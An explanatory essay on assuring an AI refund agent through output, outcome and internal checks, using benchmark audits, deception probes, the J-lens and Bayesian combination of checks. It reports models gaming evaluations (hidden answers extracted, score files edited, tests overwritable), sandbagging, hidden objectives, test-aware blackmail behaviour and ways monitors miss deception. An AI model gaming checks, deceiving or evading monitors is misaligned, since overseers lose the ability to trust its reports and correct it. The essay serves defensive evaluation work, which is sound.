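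A run that falls between the two comparisons is unresolved. Operators need this third verdict because forcing such runs into pass or fail distorts both error rates. *Verify by Doing* (2026) includes the sensible rule that evaluators should conclude only what the observed effect supports. A tool's success message doesn't prove that everything the user requested has happened, and being unable to access the final state doesn't prove failure. *V³AST-Bench* similarly leaves a result unresolved if evidence collection fails, unless other evidence has already established harm. If many runs stay unresolved, the operator should report their number next to the pass rate.

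A holding period delays the effect until the operator has checked it. The payment service could accept the refund agent's requests but release the money four hours later, after the ledger comparison has run. This would have stopped both extra refunds in Bosch's example. However, every customer has to wait, including the great majority whose refunds are correct, so an operator might hold only large refunds or those from runs that requested more than one. The hold also has to last until the check is finished, so four hours would not help a company that reconciles its books every three weeks.

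Staging is another option when an action can't be reversed. The agent works on a copy of the system, and the operator applies the changes to the real one after comparing them with the permitted list. MobileGym's simulator can restore its full state after a run that includes transfers or deletions. *Planarian* (2026) covers the harder case of an agent that changes both its own machine and remote services. It argues that recovery has to cover both kinds of state and keep them consistent with the agent's context, the text the model is working from. If an operator cancels a staged refund but leaves the payment tool's success message in the agent's context, the agent will tell the customer that the money is on its way.

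Neither a copy nor a rollback can undo an email that a customer has read. A model may also act differently if it recognises that it is working in a staging copy, a weakness that AISI found in its simulations. A holding period avoids most of this problem because the agent handles a real request in the real system, and only the release of the money is delayed.

### Outcomes with no agreed measure

The ledger can show that the customer received 40, but not whether the refund resolved the complaint. The operator needs a proxy for that, such as whether the customer reopens the ticket within 30 days. A proxy is easy to measure and covers every run, but it can improve while the actual outcome gets worse, for example if the agent makes tickets hard to reopen.

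In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the choice of metric can be highly subjective when no correct answer exists. They warn about metrics an agent can raise without doing the task, and recommend sampling to estimate how much damage an unavoidable flaw does. For the refund agent, that could mean phoning randomly selected customers and comparing their answers with the proxy.

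Sampling also suits outcomes that are measurable but take a lot of work to check, such as tracing a payment through every company system. If a share p of runs is bad, a random sample of n runs contains at least one bad run with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 2% rate, a sample of 150 runs has about a 95% chance of including one. If the operator fully checks 300 runs and finds no bad ones, the true rate is probably below 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate after a clean sample is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Sampling is a poor way to stop harm, though. If 200 of 10,000 runs are bad, a sample of 300 would find about six of them and miss the rest.

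### When the outcome check is wrong

An outcome check has a miss rate and a false alarm rate, and both can be high. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks for agents and found that in seven of them, a passing result did not reliably mean the agent had succeeded. Their best-known example is τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. It includes deliberately impossible tasks, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes these if it leaves the database unchanged. They make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, so an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline set, better than an agent built on GPT-4o.

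When policy forbids a refund, the refund ledger should stay unchanged, but it will also stay unchanged if the agent crashes before replying. The operator therefore also has to check that the customer received a correct explanation. Before deployment, it also helps to run an agent that does nothing through all the checks. If that agent passes 30% of the test cases, a real agent's 85% should be compared with 30% rather than with zero.

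Another of their examples is CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that counted one type of task as complete if a certain command appeared in the database log, although the log can include commands the database never executed. This flaw alone inflated measured performance by 32.5%. An operator who verifies refunds by searching a log for the word "refund" makes the same mistake, because the log may show a refund that was requested but never issued.

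Other benchmarks failed because the agent could reach the grading material. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the contents without the password. It could substitute a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) follows Zhu and colleagues' checklist and avoids this problem. A separate evaluator computes each score on data that the agent cannot reach, and does not use code that the agent wrote.

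Checks also go out of date. In OSWorld's Chrome section, 13 of 46 tasks had stopped working because websites had changed since the benchmark's release, so the benchmark understated one agent's performance by 28 percentage points. A refund check would break similarly if the payment company renamed a field.

Benchmarks can contain many flaws even after expert review. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from real projects, which OpenAI released in 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each candidate. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and the fix has to pass all of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. At least 59.4% of those had material flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details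 that a correct fix could reasonably handle differently. For example, one test imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently over 64 runs, which made them the most likely to have tests that reject correct work. About 82 of them were flawed, or 16% of the full set, and that is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The selection was also likely to miss tests that accept wrong fixes, since a model would tend to pass those problems. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix.

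Passing a flawed test can be a warning sign that a model is relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. The test therefore partly measured the model's memory.

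OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an independent audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of cases unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate may be higher partly because it also counted tasks whose tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

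The best models had reached 80.3% on these public tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, those models must have passed some of the broken ones. An operator who tunes an agent to raise its pass rate could likewise be tuning it to the flaws in the check. The operator can find out by having someone read a sample of passes as well as the failures.

### When the agent games the check

The failures above are accidental, but an agent can also look for weaknesses in the checks. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, encountered this in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, more often in Sol than in any other public model it had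 tested with the same agent software. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

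METR counts cheating as failure in its standard method, but does not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes gives a value far beyond the range that the task suite can measure reliably.

For an operator, cheating should normally count as failure, because the claim is about authorised work. A refund agent that closes a ticket by editing the ticket database has not resolved anything. The operator should decide how to count cheating before looking at the results, when there is less temptation to choose the more flattering number, and should report the gamed runs separately. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model UK AISI tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time, with Sol's rate at 12.6%.

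Cheating can be counted as failure only if someone detects it; otherwise it stays in the data as success. METR was somewhat reassured by how overt Sol's misbehaviour was, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more worrying tendencies. But METR says it could be more concerned if a future model showed much less visible misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ruling that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-deployment testing does not provide.

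## Reading internal signals

METR's worry about a model that misbehaves less visibly also applies to the refund agent. If the agent's report is accurate and matches the ledger, the output and outcome checks have nothing to flag, but they don't establish claim C, that the agent is not concealing aims or actions. Any further evidence has to come from the model's activations.

### From activations to a probe

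A language model processes each token through a fixed series of stages called layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, typically thousands, and each layer uses the list to update its values. Early on, the list holds little more than the token's identity. At the end, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every possible next token. An activation vector, h, is a copy of the list for one token at one layer. The middle layers matter most for assurance because the list there can hold information that never reaches the text.

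A linear probe turns h into a single score. An operator with access to the refund agent's weights could build one in five steps:

1. Collect runs and label each one deceptive or honest.
2. Feed each transcript through the model and save h at a chosen stage, for example averaged over the tokens of the reply.
3. Fit a weight for every number in h, plus a constant b, so that score = w·h + b comes out high on deceptive runs and low on honest ones. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights.
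4. On labelled runs left out of step 3, choose the threshold above which the probe flags a run.
5. Measure the miss rate and false alarm rate on a further set of labelled runs.

Suppose h had only two numbers, and the fit gave w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = −0.2. A run with h = (2.0, 1.0) scores 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.9. A run with h = (0.5, 1.2) scores 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.4. With a threshold of 0.6, the probe flags the first run and passes the second. If 10 of 1,000 held-out honest runs score above 0.6, the false alarm rate is about 1%. With only 300 honest runs, a 1% rate would mean three false alarms, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

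The sum takes almost no computing power once the model has run. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by McKenzie and colleagues that detects high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice. It rivalled language models fine-tuned for the same job while using up to a million times less compute, which makes probes attractive as the first check in a cascade. For step 2, averaging over tokens, or weighting them by relevance, worked better than taking only the last token or the highest score.

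A probe learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples it is trained on. If the deceptive runs in the training set happen to be longer, or more often about money, the probe may learn to detect length or talk of money instead of deception. It may also pick up information that the model encodes but never uses.

### The 2025 deception probe

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained several probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested the probes on situations unlike the training examples, including one in which the model conceals insider trading and another in which it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, logistic regression gave the best results.

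Seth and Sankarapu cite AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 from this study. An AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. They also cite a catch rate of 95–99% at a 1% false alarm rate. That miss rate of 1–5% would be far better than the 20% assumed for the hypothetical judge in the earlier refund agent example.

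The 1% false-alarm rate may not carry over to other settings, because it depends on which good runs the researchers used to measure it, and Seth and Sankarapu don't specify them. The study compared deceptive responses with honest ones and with transcripts unrelated to deception. A threshold set on recipes and small talk would probably raise more false alarms on a support agent that rightly declines to explain the company's fraud rules. An operator would have to reset the threshold using the agent's own good runs.

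A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents that use tools, tested a falsification probe on transcripts from Google's Gemini. Its AUROC was 0.979, well within the range that Seth and Sankarapu cite. The probe caught 56.8% of the bad runs at a false alarm rate of 2% on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, while an operator uses one, usually set to keep false alarms rare.

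Those false alarm rates are also per turn, and an agent's run has many turns. If the operator flags a run whenever any turn crosses the threshold, a good run of 20 turns has about an 18% chance of being flagged at the 1% setting, assuming false alarms are independent across turns. They probably cluster, which would lower the figure, but the operator should still measure the rate per run.

The activations in this experiment came from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model that processed text Gemini had already written. Such a probe checks Gemini's output and gives no evidence about its internals, so it belongs to the output layer even though it uses activations. The result is still a reason not to judge any probe by its AUROC alone.

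Fiction is another source of false alarms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) discusses the kind of probe that Apollo used, which is trained on pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. These probes often flag harmless story-writing and roleplay, so they may be detecting something broader, such as the difference between factual and creative text. Many companies give a support agent a name and a personality, and the operator would need to test whether that is enough roleplay to raise the probe's score.

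Studies comparing internal signals with monitors that read only text have had mixed results. *Telling FIBS* lists studies in which probes matched or beat text monitors, including one on models that lie in response to unsafe requests. It also cites a 2026 study in which access to a model's internals gave an automated auditing agent no advantage.

### The shortage of trustworthy labels

Step 1 of the recipe, labelling runs as deceptive or honest, is the hardest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need to test whether a deception detector works. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Labelling a run as deceptive in this sense requires knowing what the model believed and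 what it was trying to achieve.

A trained reflex can look the same as a strategy. Researchers once fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, but the model was probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. It is harder to classify the behaviour of a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. That got past the monitor, but the model could have been planning to deceive the monitor or could have just learned a habit of phrasing. To tell which, an experimenter has to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the monitor would believe.

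Roleplay causes a different ambiguity, which affects the insider-trading test in the Apollo study. The prompt tells the model that it is a trading bot called Alpha and gives it an elaborate persona. When "Alpha" lies to its boss, the model may be trying to deceive someone or may be playing its assigned part. Smith and colleagues found signs of roleplay on another benchmark, MASK. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent questioned by the President, it described the agent's posture and adrenaline between lines of dialogue. When asked what sort of person would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

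A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the experimenters told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it mostly kept to that identity under questioning, but the instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They conclude that Gemini's claim to be Qwen is better described as a changed belief than a lie. If so, a dataset that labelled the claim deceptive would train the probe to treat an honest answer as deception.

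Researchers can clearly label some runs as deceptive when the model admits the deception in its chain of thought. But this method labels every run with silent deception as honest, so a detector that only recognises written admissions appears perfect. Researchers can instead fine-tune a model to hold a known false belief, but they still have to determine whether the model actually believes it.

Asking the model whether it sandbags is no better. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models and to models known to sandbag. Among the ordinary models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model in the Apollo study, made false admissions on 3 of the 11 questions, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so on 6. Three other ordinary models made no false admissions.

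Agents partly avoid this problem because their reports can be checked against their actions. The refund operator can compare each report with the ledger and label, with near certainty, the runs in which the report left out a payment. A probe trained on those labels would detect omissions, whether deliberate or careless. This would be useful for claim A if policy requires complete reports, but claim C requires distinguishing concealment from forgetfulness, which the probe wouldn't do.

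A probe trained on simple lies may generalise to strategic deception, provided that the different kinds of deception leave some common trace in the activations. Smith and colleagues argue only that nobody can currently check whether it does. A probe's published miss rate therefore describes the kind of deception in the test set, and an operator doesn't know its miss rate for claim C.

### The J-lens

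Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, can be built without labels, but judging what its readings mean still requires them. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens takes an activation from the middle of the model and returns a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

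The calculation starts with a small nudge. If one number in h changes slightly, the numbers at the model's final stage change too, at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these sensitivities. It differs from one prompt to the next, so the researchers averaged it over token positions and a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix, J, for each stage. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step, in which the matrix W turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

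scores = W · norm(J · h)

Here "norm" rescales the vector as the model normally would. The averaging is important because a sensitivity measured on a single prompt combines the model's general readiness to output a word with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging over many prompts leaves the general readiness.

Every word therefore has its own J-lens vector, v, and its score is v·h, apart from the rescaling. With h = (2.0, 1.0) again, if the vector for "refund" were (1.0, 0.5) and the vector for "fraud" were (0.5, −1.0), the scores would be 2.5 and 0, so "refund" would rank higher. The J-lens computes the same sum as a probe, but v comes from the model's own calculations instead of from labelled runs.

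Experiments give some evidence that the activations behind these readings affect the model's output. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "Soccer" ranked high on the lens just before the model named it. When they swapped the "Soccer" component of the activations for an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the substitute word into the model's top five candidates 88% of the time. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested a similar intervention on 19 smaller models. In 18 of them, adding a word's vector halfway through the model made that word the top candidate for 92–100% of words. In Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52%, but it was 98.7% when the experimenters intervened later in the model.

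Only a few of the vectors are strongly active at a time. Anthropic uses the term J-space for the patterns that a small number of them, usually up to 25, can form together. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of its variance but has a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. The researchers split the activation pattern for a concept into its J-space part and the remainder, then repeated the swap with each. The swap succeeded in 59% of trials with the J-space part and in 5% with the remainder.

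### The edited score file

Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one case study from that audit, the model had the task of raising a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead of improving the system. The word "manipulation" appeared on the lens as the model typed the false values. "Realistic" appeared during the sentence in which it decided to make the edit. The researchers read this as a likely sign that the model wanted the invented numbers to look plausible.

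An operator could have found the edit without the lens by comparing the score file before and after the run. The lens adds a clue about why the model made it. A model could overwrite a score file because it misunderstood the task, and seeing "manipulation" in the lens output makes that explanation less likely. It's hard to say how much less likely, because a case study doesn't provide a miss rate or false alarm rate. Estimating those rates would require counting how often "manipulation" appears when the model edits a file legitimately, and how often it fails to appear when the model cheats.

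Anthropic's tests on deliberately misaligned models come closer to that. One model had trained first on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then on tasks where it learned to cheat. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts and read the lens as it began its reply with the word "I". Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were strongly active, even when the prompt asked for a credit-card number validator and there were no tests to cheat on. A baseline model without this training showed essentially none of these words.

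The words were already prominent in a version of the model that had trained on the documents but had not yet learned to cheat through practice. The lens could have been detecting an early disposition to cheat, but it could also have been partly detecting what the model had recently read about.

### What the J-lens can miss

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that plants instructions in material the model reads, appears as two separate words that the reader has to combine. A plan whose central idea has no one-word name may not show up clearly. At some positions the top words make no sense, and in roughly the first third of the model's stages they are mostly noise. The researchers have not measured how common unreadable results are in general, and they describe the lens as an approximate, incomplete picture of the structure they are trying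 to capture.

Processing outside the J-space is a bigger problem for assurance. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, most of what a model does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts, does not involve the J-space. When researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still held normal conversations but lost its more complex reasoning. They warn that a misaligned behaviour might become automatic with enough practice and then bypass the J-space too, and they do not claim that monitoring it would be sufficient. If the refund agent had made unauthorised refunds thousands of times in training, a lens readout with no warning signs during the next one would provide very little assurance.

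### Why an active concept does not prove intent

Even a clear reading leaves open why the model is representing the concept. Anthropic's own cases include similar words in very different circumstances:

| Words on the lens | What the model was doing |
|---|---|
| fake, fraud | Opus 4.6 was passing off its own subagent's approval as a human's |
| fake, fraud, injection | Opus 4.5 was reading search results that an auditor had fabricated |
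| fake, fictional | Sonnet 4.5 was reading an invented scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail |
| hiding | Opus 4.6 was about to call a tool, after a system prompt that described tool calls as private |

The words describe the model's own dishonesty only in the first row. In the second, the model had correctly recognised someone else's dishonesty. Mitiga's caution about a "blackmail" signal while an agent reads a phishing report also applies here. The refund agent would face the same problem constantly, because customers write to say that a charge is fraudulent, and "fraud" would probably be active while the agent reads their messages.

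The lens returns a list of concepts without the relations between them. A reading of "customer", "hide" and "payment" could mean that an agent is hiding a payment from a customer, that a customer is hiding a payment from a spouse, or that a policy forbids hiding payments from customers. A concept can also appear because an instruction mentions it. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared more often than if they had never mentioned it. A system prompt that warns the refund agent not to deceive anyone could therefore make "deceive" appear in the reading even when the agent is honest.

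An operator can narrow the possibilities by checking where in the run the word appears, and whether it also appears when the same model handles a similar but harmless ticket. Removing the concept from the activations gives stronger evidence. If the agent then acts differently, the concept contributed to the original action. This still doesn't show that the agent chose to commit fraud, because a model that considers fraud and decides against it also uses the concept.

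### The blind auditing exercise

The audits above looked for signs of something the researchers already suspected. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a blind exercise that tested whether teams could uncover an objective they hadn't been told about. Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that reward models, the automated graders used in its training, had a fixed set of biases, such as rating responses higher when they included chocolate in recipes or advised people to drink bottled water. The model learned to cater to those biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

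Seth and Sankarapu report that the teams with interpretability tools materially outperformed the team without access to the data. They present this as a positive case for internal evidence, but the comparison varies both the tools and the data access. A team that can search the training data might find the documents about biased graders without examining any activations. The exercise is therefore better evidence for deeper access in general than for reading activations.

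Anthropic later tried the J-lens on the same model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its replies, even to questions like "What is 17 times 23?", and neither appeared in a baseline model without the objective. The logit lens, an older method that omits the correction by J, found neither word. The test wasn't blind, because the researchers knew the objective when they counted those two words. An auditor who didn't know it would have had to pick them out from a list that also included "ai", "chat" and "assistant". Comparing the results with those from a similar model that lacks the objective would make that easier, but few operators will have such a model.

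### Whether internal evidence should be required

Seth and Sankarapu hold that behavioural tests can't show the absence of deception or a hidden objective, so they consider internal evidence necessary for such claims. They don't think interpretability is mature enough to establish these claims on its own. They propose a pilot in which a provider would supply a probe, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and an experiment that disables parts of the model and measures the effect on its behaviour. An independent verifier would reproduce all three on secure hardware and publish the result, whatever it was.

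The pilot would require an AUROC of at least 0.95 from the probe. *AgentDecept*'s probe would meet that requirement and still miss four out of five bad runs at a 1% false alarm rate. A minimum catch rate at a stated false alarm rate would be a more useful requirement. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that internal evidence could become another weak proxy that regulators trust too much. If the pilot fails, they propose that governments narrow the claims that developers must support.

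*The Open-Box Fallacy* addresses a different question, what should license a particular use of a model, and proposes six conditions. The authorisation must cover a defined domain, independent parties must be able to check the results, and someone must monitor performance after release. The system also needs an accountable organisation, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing it. A deployment must meet all six conditions to qualify. Hospitals similarly authorise surgeons through examinations, supervision and liability, without inspecting their brains.

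The paper also cites a clinical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well a model's internal representations detected hazards and how well its output reflected them. Knowing what a model represents therefore does not reliably show what it will do. The paper acknowledges that the alternative also has weaknesses. Only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had a prospective study of their performance after release, so even a well-established regime often omits the monitoring that would justify it.

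For claim B, *The Open-Box Fallacy* has the better argument. An operator can check from the ledger whether it changed as authorised, and no probe reading would alter the result. If the operator compares every new entry with the list of permitted changes, and holds payments until the comparison has run, they can support claim B even if nobody has examined the model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu would have little reason to object, since their argument concerns hidden properties and claim B describes a visible one.

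The two papers are closer on claim C than their titles suggest. *The Open-Box Fallacy* concedes that looking inside the model is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and accepts that internal evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. The remaining disagreement is whether an operator must establish claim C before deploying.

The comparison with surgeons is less convincing here. Examining surgeons is informative because those who perform well in front of examiners usually perform well afterwards, but a model that recognises a test may not. *The Open-Box Fallacy* itself cites a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished evaluation transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

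Anthropic's blackmail scenario shows how a model's awareness of being tested can affect a behavioural result. Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and of the executive's plan to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, so a behavioural evaluation alone would have found no problem. The researchers then removed J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs where the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. The 7% is not an estimate of how the model would behave in deployment, because removing those directions puts it in a state that ordinary use might never produce. The experiment does support Seth and Sankarapu's point that good behaviour in a test can depend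 on the model knowing that it is a test.

Internal evidence can therefore count against claim C, as can a contradiction between the report and the ledger, but no current method can prove it. A probe that detects nothing doesn't establish the claim, because the probe's miss rate for strategic deception is unknown. Nor does a normal lens reading, because a practised behaviour could bypass the J-space.

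The refund operator may not need claim C. With a cap on each refund, a four-hour hold and a comparison of every entry, an agent with a hidden aim could do little lasting damage to the ledger, so the operator could reasonably deploy it on claims A and B. But an agent that can delete backups or send confidential files outside the company could do permanent harm with one concealed action before any comparison runs. The operator can't establish claim C for that agent either, so it is safer to withhold those permissions.

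## What agreement between layers is worth

A refund run that passes the output, outcome and internal checks is less likely to be bad than a run that has passed only one of them. An operator who knows each check's miss rate and false alarm rate can calculate how much less likely, but the calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. Even a modest overlap in what they miss removes much of the benefit.

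### The odds formula

Odds compare the probability that a run is bad with the probability that it is good. If 1% of runs are bad, the odds are 1 to 99. When a check returns a result, Bayes' theorem gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the run is bad / probability of the result if the run is good)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A bad run passes with a probability equal to the miss rate, and a good run passes unless it sets off a false alarm, so:

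likelihood ratio of a pass = miss rate / (1 − false alarm rate)

likelihood ratio of a flag = (1 − miss rate) / false alarm rate

A ratio below 1 lowers the probability that a run is bad, and a ratio above 1 raises it. A result with a ratio of exactly 1 provides no evidence, however much work went into the check.

With three layers, the fraction has to compare the probabilities of all three results occurring together. Suppose that among bad runs, one check's result tells the operator nothing about another's, and that the same holds among good runs. This is conditional independence, and it allows the operator to multiply the separate ratios:

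posterior odds = prior odds × output ratio × outcome ratio × internals ratio

The condition fails if bad runs that get past the judge are more likely than other bad runs to get past the ledger comparison. The results can still be related across all runs, because checks that work will tend to flag the same bad runs.

Medical researchers use the same multiplication to combine diagnostic tests. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* warns that this leads to incorrect inferences when the tests are dependent. Its alternative is to measure each later test's accuracy separately for each result the earlier tests can give. For the refund agent, that would mean measuring the internal check's miss rate only on bad runs that the output and outcome checks had already passed, and few operators will have many such runs.

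The ratios also have to describe the same kind of bad run. In the example below, a run is bad if it breaks claim B, that the ledger changed as authorised and nowhere else. The internal check's miss rate is then the share of bad runs that it passes, which may be very different from the share of lies that it passes. An operator therefore can't use a probe's published miss rate for deception in a calculation about payments.

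### An invented case

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1% of refund runs are bad and that the three layers have these error rates:

| Layer | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Ratio for a pass | Ratio for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 30% | 5% | 0.30 / 0.95 = 0.316 | 0.70 / 0.05 = 14 |
| Outcome | 20% | 2% | 0.20 / 0.98 = 0.204 | 0.80 / 0.02 = 40 |
| Internals | 40% | 1% | 0.40 / 0.99 = 0.404 | 0.60 / 0.01 = 60 |

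If all three layers pass a run, the odds that it is bad are 1/99 × 0.316 × 0.204 × 0.404 = 0.000263, or about 1 bad run in 3,800. If only the output and outcome checks are used and both pass, the odds are 1/99 × 0.316 × 0.204 = 0.000651, or about 1 bad run in 1,540. Adding a pass from the internal check cuts the remaining risk by about 60%.

Counting runs gives the same answer. Of a million runs, 10,000 are bad. The output check passes 3,000 of those, the outcome check passes 600 of the 3,000, and the internal check passes 240 of the 600. About 912,500 of the 990,000 good runs also pass all three. The operator ends up with 240 bad runs among roughly 912,700 that look clean, which is 1 in 3,800.

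If the internal check flags a run that the other two have passed, the odds that the run is bad are 1/99 × 0.316 × 0.204 × 60 = 0.039, a probability of 0.039 / 1.039, or about 3.8%. A flag from the internal check is the strongest single result in the table, yet more than 96% of these lone flags are false alarms, because bad runs are rare and passing the other two checks makes a run even less likely to be bad. A 3.8% risk may still justify an investigation, depending on what a missed refund would cost.

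### A shared blind spot

The multiplication fails if some bad runs are hard for every layer to detect. Suppose the company's ticketing system sometimes attaches the wrong account number to a complaint. The agent refunds that account, although the customer asked for the money to go to a different one. The output check compares the request with the ticket and passes it. The outcome check also passes the run, because its list of permitted changes comes from the same ticket. The internal check finds nothing either, because the agent isn't hiding anything.

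Suppose that 15% of bad runs escape all three layers in this way, while each layer's overall miss rate stays the same. An operator who measured the layers one at a time would see no difference from the first example. The combined result changes as follows:

1. Of the 10,000 bad runs in a million, 1,500 are in the blind spot and 8,500 are not.
2. The output check still misses 3,000 bad runs in all. The blind spot accounts for 1,500 of them, so the check misses 1,500 of the other 8,500, or 17.6%.
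3. By the same subtraction, the outcome check misses 500 of the 8,500 (5.9%), and the internal check misses 2,500 (29.4%).
4. If the layers fail independently on those 8,500 runs, all three miss 8,500 × 0.176 × 0.059 × 0.294, or about 26.
5. Adding the 1,500 from the blind spot gives 1,526 bad runs that pass everything, alongside the same 912,500 good ones. About 1 in 600 is bad.

With only the output and outcome checks, about 88 of the ordinary bad runs get through (8,500 × 0.176 × 0.059). The blind spot brings the total to 1,588 bad runs, against about 921,700 good runs, or 1 in 580. Adding the internal check improves this to 1 in 600.

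After two passes, the internal check is almost useless, even though its overall miss rate is still 40%. Of the 1,588 bad runs that reach it, 1,500 are in the blind spot, so it misses 96% of them. The ratio for its pass is about 0.97 instead of 0.40. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine, where if two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among the patients the first has passed.

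If the internal check doesn't share the blind spot, it misses the usual 40% of those 1,588 runs, or 635, and about 1 run in 1,440 is bad. The check might avoid the blind spot if the model internally represented the mismatch between the name on the ticket and the account, and a probe could detect that. A check with the same measured error rates can therefore remove either 60% or 3% of the remaining risk, and the operator can't tell which by measuring each layer separately.

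Smaller blind spots also do damage. The next table repeats the calculation for blind spots of different sizes, assuming that all three layers share them.

| Share of bad runs in the blind spot | Bad runs after two passes | Bad runs after three passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,540 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 2,860 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,030 | 1 in 1,410 |
| 15% | 1 in 580 | 1 in 600 |

With a 5% blind spot, three layers give less assurance than two independent ones would. Improving the third layer helps very little once the blind spot is large. With a 15% blind spot, even an internal check that caught every bad run outside it and never raised a false alarm would leave 1,500 bad runs among the 921,700 good ones, or about 1 in 615.

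The blind spot also changes how likely a run is to be bad when only the internal check flags it. If all three layers share a 15% blind spot, the probability is only about 0.7%, because the first two checks have already caught most of the bad runs that the internal check could detect. If only the output and outcome checks share it, the probability rises to 9.4%. The 3.8% from the first example could therefore be far too high or far too low.

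### Shared false alarms

Layers can also raise false alarms together. A customer's message about fraud, for example, might set off both the judge that reads the output and the internal check, even when the agent handles the ticket correctly.

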